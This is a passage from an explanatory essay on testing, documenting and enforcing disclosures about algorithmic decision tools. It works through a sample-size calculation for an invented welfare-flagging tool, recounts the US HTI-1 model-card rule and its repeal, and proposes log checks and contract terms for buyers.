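With too few readers, a useful page could look useless by chance. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed errors from 40% to 25%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If every judgement were independent, the number of judgements needed in each group would be:

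n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%. With error rates of 0.40 and 0.25, the formula gives about 150 judgements per group. Each caseworker judges ten wrong flags, so 15 caseworkers per group would provide that number, but they may not be enough.

But one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. A trusting caseworker will accept far more wrong flags than a suspicious one, so ten judgements from one person give the company less information than ten from different people. The standard correction multiplies the number of judgements needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.2, the correction is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the company needs about 420 judgements from 42 caseworkers in each group.

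Giving each caseworker more claims doesn't greatly reduce the number of caseworkers needed. With 20 wrong flags each, the company would still need 36 per group. Detecting the rise in needless overrides from 10% to 20% takes more, 55 per group, so a test designed only around missed errors could easily fail to detect that harm.

Few benefits offices could spare 110 caseworkers. With ten in each group, missed errors would have to fall from 40% to about 12% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The provider could run a larger test by combining staff from several customers. A single office could manage with fewer people by testing the same caseworkers before and after they read the page, using two equally difficult sets of claims. Some of them should take both tests without reading the page, to show how much of any improvement comes from practice.

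### Whether informed people oversee any better

The most serious objection to this work is that people may oversee AI systems badly even when a document informs them well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that the great majority of research, in government and other settings, suggests people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Two cases described earlier fit this pattern. Doctors corrected only a small part of the bias in the US health tool, and people who could see how a model priced apartments followed its worst mistake more closely than people who couldn't.

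Green also argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work can create a false sense of security and make the vendors and policymakers behind an algorithm less accountable for the damage it causes. A clear first page could add to this problem, since a company could point to the warnings on it and blame the caseworker.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, supports part of this argument. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, which are what overseers do. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

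Contrary to the average, the combination tended to beat both people and the AI when people alone were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Caseworkers may well be more accurate than the invented tool, because they can read letters that it doesn't process and most of its flags are wrong. The office could check by having another group of caseworkers judge the same claims without flags. If they made fewer mistakes than colleagues who had both the tool and the page, the tool would be causing mistakes that the better-written page hadn't prevented.

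There is also evidence from real work that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the screening tool to show some incorrect scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They still had other information about each case besides the score. The study covered only one workplace, but its staff had more in common with caseworkers than most volunteers in online experiments do.

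Testing documents is compatible with Green's own proposal that, before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should show that evidence supports the oversight it plans and get public approval. Comparing caseworkers with and without the page could supply some of that evidence, provided the office decides in advance what result would count as failure. Suppose the invented office had decided not to treat caseworkers' review as a safeguard if they still accepted more than 20% of wrong flags with the page. They accepted 25%, so the page would have failed despite the improvement. The office would then have to add a second check before stopping any payment, or give up the tool.

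Another approach is to hide the model's involvement from reviewers so that they can't defer to it. DWP doesn't tell its reviewers that a referral came from the model or show them a risk score, and it mixes in requests from a control group. Reviewers who don't know that a model was involved can't notice when it starts to fail, so the department depends on the people who monitor overall results. Those people need the full account of the model, and the page for reviewers should only explain how to check a request.

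## Keeping the document true and holding people to it

The company behind the invented welfare tool last checked its page for caseworkers on 1 December 2026. It will retrain the tool in January, and the page may then be wrong about how many flags are correct or which claimants need extra care, even if nobody has lied. Amsterdam's public register still describes Smart Check as better than the city's own staff, three years after the pilot ended.

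### What makes a document enforceable

People can hold a provider to a document if the document names its author, has a version number that matches the running system, and makes claims that somebody can check, and if someone is entitled to check those claims and there is a consequence when they are false.

Suppose the invented office finds that far fewer than 14 flags in 100 are right. If the page has no version number, the company can reply that the figure was for last year's tool. If the company promised only "high accuracy", the office has no figure to compare its finding with. If the contract forbids testing, the office may never find out. And if a false figure has no consequences for the company, the company has little reason to correct it. The author matters because somebody has to answer the office's email and have the authority to change the text.

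The California Department of Justice (2026) points to a Texas settlement over claims that Pieces Technologies made to hospitals. The company sold software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. By the rule that divides 3 by the number of cases checked, direct testing could support that claim only with about 300,000 summaries and no severe errors. The state could pursue the claim because it was specific enough to be shown false, and in 2024 the attorney general concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them.

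### The US model card rule for health software

For almost two years, the United States required something close to an enforceable model card. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but HHS (2023) reported that certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals.

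ONC finalised its HTI-1 rule in December 2023. From 1 January 2025, the rule required certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to let users see 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. Michael Craige, the founder of Precoh, lists the nine groups they fall into in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

| Group | Number of attributes | What the developer had to describe |
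|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who paid for it, and what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and its role in the decision |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Which patients the training data included, and whether the tool uses facts such as race |
| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
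| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where, how and on which patients |
| Performance measures | 5 | Results for validity and fairness, and any studies of patients' outcomes |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How often anyone monitors validity and fairness, and the results on local data |
| Update schedule | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

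Developers could mark some attributes, including the results of outside tests, as unavailable, so the rule didn't require those tests. But a hospital could see what was missing and ask about it. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools and regularly review both their risk management and the source attributes.

ONC proposed removing these requirements in December 2025, in a package called HTI-5, and finalised the removal on 26 October 2026. The removal takes effect on 28 December, before the end of the rule's second year, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

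### Why the agency removed it

The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), relied heavily on reports from software developers, who said that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use source attributes while treating patients. The agency added that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one.

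It also doubted the benefits. When the agency wrote HTI-1, it estimated that hospitals would choose better sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. By late 2025, it had found no research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. Developers of certified software also complained that rivals outside the programme could sell similar tools without disclosing anything, and the agency accepted that it lacked the power to treat them alike. Finally, it argued that the requirements held back innovation and conflicted with a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI.

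Nonalgorithmic summarises the reasons given for the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The estimates of expected savings cover the whole package of changes, so they don't show how much the cards alone cost. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the official estimate for the final rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The $1.55 billion is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year for ever, discounted at 7%. The original proposal would have removed 34 criteria, yet ONC's *HTI 5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) put its savings at $1.53 billion.

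### Who objected

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that the cards' real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health information, made this argument in its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026). Health systems request model cards from vendors when they consider buying a tool, and use the cards to advise staff. AMIA's physician members said they might not always read the information but would distrust a tool that came without it.

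AMIA also thought the decision was premature. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply, so 2025 was the only year of experience, and they had already paid the setup costs. AMIA asked what literature review or monitoring supported the agency's claim that it had found no evidence.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered each of the agency's reasons. His office had begun asking hospitals about their algorithms in 2022. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and they generally had little insight into how it worked. Some had removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether that reduced bias. Bonta took this as evidence that hospitals needed the information. He argued that if clinicians found the cards hard to use, the agency should improve them.

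The California Department of Justice also objected to leaving the matter to other rules. Under the federal rule against discrimination, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out whether its decision tools use inputs that measure characteristics such as race, sex or disability. That duty remains, but the hospital loses a standard source of that information. The FDA can't fill the whole gap either. The Regulatory Review notes that many tools in hospitals fall outside the agency's jurisdiction, including some that hospitals develop themselves.

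The EHR Association (2026), which represents the companies that make the record software, welcomed the final rule. It had an interest in the outcome, and the agency took the claim that clinicians lacked time from the association's 2025 letter. Bonta also had an interest, because officials who enforce consumer law benefit from having more documents to examine.

### What low use at the bedside shows

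Nobody seems to have published a count of how often anyone opened the cards. The agency said it had no public evidence of use, which could mean that nobody used them or that people used them heavily and nobody had to report it.

Some clinicians may not have been able to open them. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask to see the source attributes, but explained that each customer, such as a hospital, decided who had access, where and when. A clinician whose hospital hadn't switched on access would count as a non-reader.

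It is still very plausible that few clinicians read the cards. A nurse responding to an alert needs to know what to check and whom to call, but most of the 31 attributes are things a buyer would ask about. HHS itself presented the information in 2023 as meant for clinical users, so part of the problem is the audience it chose.

Counting readers is also a poor way to measure the value of a document written for buyers. At a hospital with 3,000 clinical staff, a separate 12-person committee might read the card before every purchase, and nobody else might read it at all. The committee would be only 0.4% of the potential readers, but its decision would affect every patient the tool scored.

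Some institutions appear to have used the attributes. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance guide for academic medical centres, requires them before a hospital accepts a clinical AI tool. Duke University's health innovation institute revised its one-page label to match them (DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*). Neither document shows how many hospitals did the same, or whether any of them rejected a bad tool as a result.

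The supporters' other evidence is mostly about what people want. AMIA cites a survey in which 78% of physicians said it would be useful to know how a tool's performance is monitored. California cites one by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of roughly 150 respondents rated transparency as important. People readily say in surveys that they value such information, but many of them may never read the document.

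So the agency had a good case for no longer requiring software to show clinicians the cards, but a weak one for ending the duty to give hospitals the information. It could have asked vendors to log who opened the cards and asked hospitals whether a card had ever changed a purchase. In June 2026, HHS reported that the health sector still wanted help evaluating AI tools (Olsen 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

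### How complete voluntary documents are

From 28 December, US hospitals will depend largely on what vendors choose to disclose or what the hospitals can negotiate. Voluntary documents tend to be least complete on what overseers most need to know.

A 2024 study of some 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, led by Weixin Liang, found that developers filled in the training section most consistently. They completed the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact much less often, and fewer than one card in five covered limitations. Models with many downloads usually had a card, but its quality varied a lot. These figures are now dated, and many of the models were hobby projects or research code that nobody was selling.

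The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

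Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new questions and companies in 2025. A high score also doesn't mean what a company discloses is true. But the rise in 2024 didn't start a steady trend, and a buyer can't assume the next version of a model will come with as much information as the last.

Even documents that companies file with a regulator can leave out basic facts. The Regulatory Review cites a 2025 analysis of the public summaries that manufacturers submit for most AI medical devices in the United States. Most of these summaries lacked details of the study design, the sample size or the patients' demographics.

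### When to revise the document

The provider should decide in advance which events trigger a revision, because a yearly review can come eleven months too late. These events would apply to the invented tool:

| Event | What to check again | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the model | Every error rate and warning | The company |
| The office moves the threshold | Number of flags, precision and recall | The team manager |
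| The claim form or the benefit rules change | Inputs and the base rate | The office's policy staff |
| The supplier updates the language model that summarises files | All the tests of summaries | The company |
| The office changes how staff review flags | The description of the human steps | The team manager |
| The log no longer matches the stated figures | The figures, overall and by group | Whoever checks the log |
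| An appeal or complaint reveals a new kind of mistake | The warnings | Caseworkers and claimants' advisers |

The office notices several of these events before the company does, so it needs an address to report them to. The company then repeats the relevant tests, corrects every layer of the document, and puts a short note about the change at the top of the caseworkers' page. If it has to release an urgent update before the tests are finished, it should warn on that page that the old figures may no longer apply.

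The software can show the model's version beside the version the page describes, with a warning if they differ. The Regulatory Review similarly proposes that hospitals have source attributes with version numbers, in a format other software can read, so that committees and insurers can check them continuously.

The company should also keep the old versions. A claimant who appeals in June against a decision made in December needs to know what staff were told about the tool in December.

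### Checking the document against the log

The page for caseworkers states that about 14 in every 100 flags are right. Suppose the office checks this by picking 500 flags at random and having experienced staff review each one thoroughly, without holding up any payments. They find overpayments in 40 of the claims, or 8 in every 100.

If the page were correct, the office would expect 70. The typical variation between samples, the standard deviation, is:

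√(500 × 0.14 × 0.86) ≈ 7.8

If the tool's true precision were 14%, about 95% of samples would contain between 55 and 85 correct flags, and only about one in 40,000 would contain 40 or fewer. The office found 40, so chance is a very poor explanation. The tool's real precision at this office is probably between 6% and 11%.

This treats the company's 14% as exact, but it came from a sample too. If the company had tested only 100 flags and found 14 right, a gap this large between the two samples would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If it had found 28 right out of 200, that chance would be about 1.5%. The company could dispute the result more easily if its own test was small, which is another reason for a buyer to insist on knowing sample sizes.

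The check shows that the page is wrong for this office, but not why. The table gives three changes that could each alone reduce precision from 14% to 8%, starting from the tool's original recall of 80%, false alarm rate of 5% and base rate of 1%.

| What changed | Flags per 100,000 claims | Overpayments among unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the page is right) | 5,750 | 1 in 471 |
| Overpayments became rarer, from 1% to 0.54% of claims | 5,405 | 1 in 875 |
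| The false alarm rate rose from 5% to 9.3% | 10,000 | 1 in 450 |
| Recall fell from 80% to 43% | 5,380 | 1 in 166 |

A rise in false alarms would be obvious, because the list would grow by almost three-quarters. The other two explanations would produce nearly the same number of flags, so to distinguish them the office has to review claims that the tool didn't flag. In a random sample of 1,000 of these, it could expect about one overpayment if overpayments had become rarer, and about six if the tool had started missing them. If overpayments are rarer, the office only needs to update the figure on the page, but if the tool is missing more than half of them, the office may need to switch it off.

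The office can use the log of overrides to run a quicker check every month. If the page is right, caseworkers should clear about 86 flags in 100. If they clear only 50, they are investigating the other 50, and at most 14 of those contain an overpayment, so at least 36 of the investigations are needless. If they clear 95, they must be missing at least 9 of the 14 overpayments. The calculation depends on the 14% being right, so the office still needs an occasional full review.

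Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments in advance shows why the log should record what people changed. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised that to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't (22 of every 38). That isn't necessarily the AI's error rate, since a system may deliberately leave uncertain cases to people. But without a record of both stages, nobody could even ask how often the AI was wrong. Other records from the trial, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, showed that the government had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors without announcing it.

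### Terms for the buyer's contract

A buyer who can't rely on a rule can put the same duties in the contract. Nonalgorithmic advises US hospitals to require the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. It also advises them to monitor tools themselves and record overridden alerts and reversed outputs. AMIA warns that vendors may start charging extra for features that certification used to guarantee, so a hospital should settle the price of documentation before it signs.

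The invented office could ask for these terms:

- The company supplies the full document before the office signs, including sample sizes and the results for each group.
- It gives 30 days' notice of any update that could change the scores, with new test results.
- The office may test the tool, export its logs, and show both to an independent reviewer.
- The company names a person who answers questions about the document within five working days.
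- The office may tell other customers and the regulator about faults.

A contract also needs a consequence that both sides can predict. This clause is an invented example:

> The supplier states that about 14% of flags are right at a threshold of 70. Every six months, the office may review 500 flags chosen at random. If fewer than 50 are right, the supplier will investigate the cause and correct the document within 30 days. If the cause is a change in the tool, the office may stop using and paying for the tool until the supplier has fixed it.

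The limit of 50 allows for bad luck. A tool with a true precision of 14% would fall below it only about 3 times in 1,000, compared with about 94% of the time for a tool with a precision of 8%. The clause also separates the duty to correct the document from the penalty, because the company shouldn't lose money just because claimants make fewer mistakes.

Small buyers may not be able to negotiate any of this. A benefits office could join with others that use the same tool, but a rural hospital with one possible supplier has little to bargain with. This is the strongest practical argument for a rule like HTI-1, which gave every hospital with certified software the same minimum regardless of how well it could negotiate.

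### Choosing what to disclose

A provider can mislead readers by publishing only its best results, even if every figure is accurate. Suppose the company behind the invented tool tests it at eight offices, on 200 flags each, and the true precision is 14% everywhere. The results would vary by chance, and the best of the eight would be about 17.5% on average. If the company published only that result, it would be reporting a real test but overstating the tool's precision.

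Leaving out examples can mislead readers too, as METR's reviewers found with the public version of Anthropic's risk report. A fixed list of questions makes selective disclosure harder, because the provider has to answer each one or leave a visible gap. Selective disclosure is also harder when the provider states how many tests it ran and how many it reports. An independent reviewer with access to the unreported tests can check those numbers.

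Competition still discourages candour when only some companies have to disclose, because a buyer may prefer a tool whose weaknesses nobody has published. The developers who complained about HTI-1 had a point here. But their complaint is at least as good a reason to extend the duty to the other companies as to abolish it, though ONC didn't have the authority to extend it.

### Whether candour invites liability

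Companies have a serious reason to hesitate to write specific warnings. If the page warns that scores are too high for people with irregular hours, a claimant who loses a flat after a false alarm can use the warning to prove that the company knew about the problem. A lawyer might well advise the company to write something vaguer.

Vague documentation also carries legal risk. A court could order the company to produce its test results and emails, and a known fault that the company left out looks worse than one it warned about. Many legal systems also treat a missing warning as a defect in itself. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, includes software and lists instructions among the things a court considers when deciding whether a product is defective. It covers harms such as injury and damage to property, so it might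 not help a claimant whose only harm was a late payment. In the Texas case, the vendor got into trouble for overstating its product's accuracy.

A warning shouldn't always excuse the company from fixing a weakness, though. If the company knows about the problem with irregular hours and could fix it cheaply, warning caseworkers instead mostly shifts the work and the blame to them. The document should state what the company is doing about each serious weakness, and by when.

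The contract can give the company a financial reason to disclose weaknesses. The office could agree not to claim damages for a weakness that the company disclosed accurately before the sale and is correcting on schedule, while keeping its full rights over any weakness the company knew about and left out. This term would bind only the office and the company, so claimants would keep whatever rights the law gives them.
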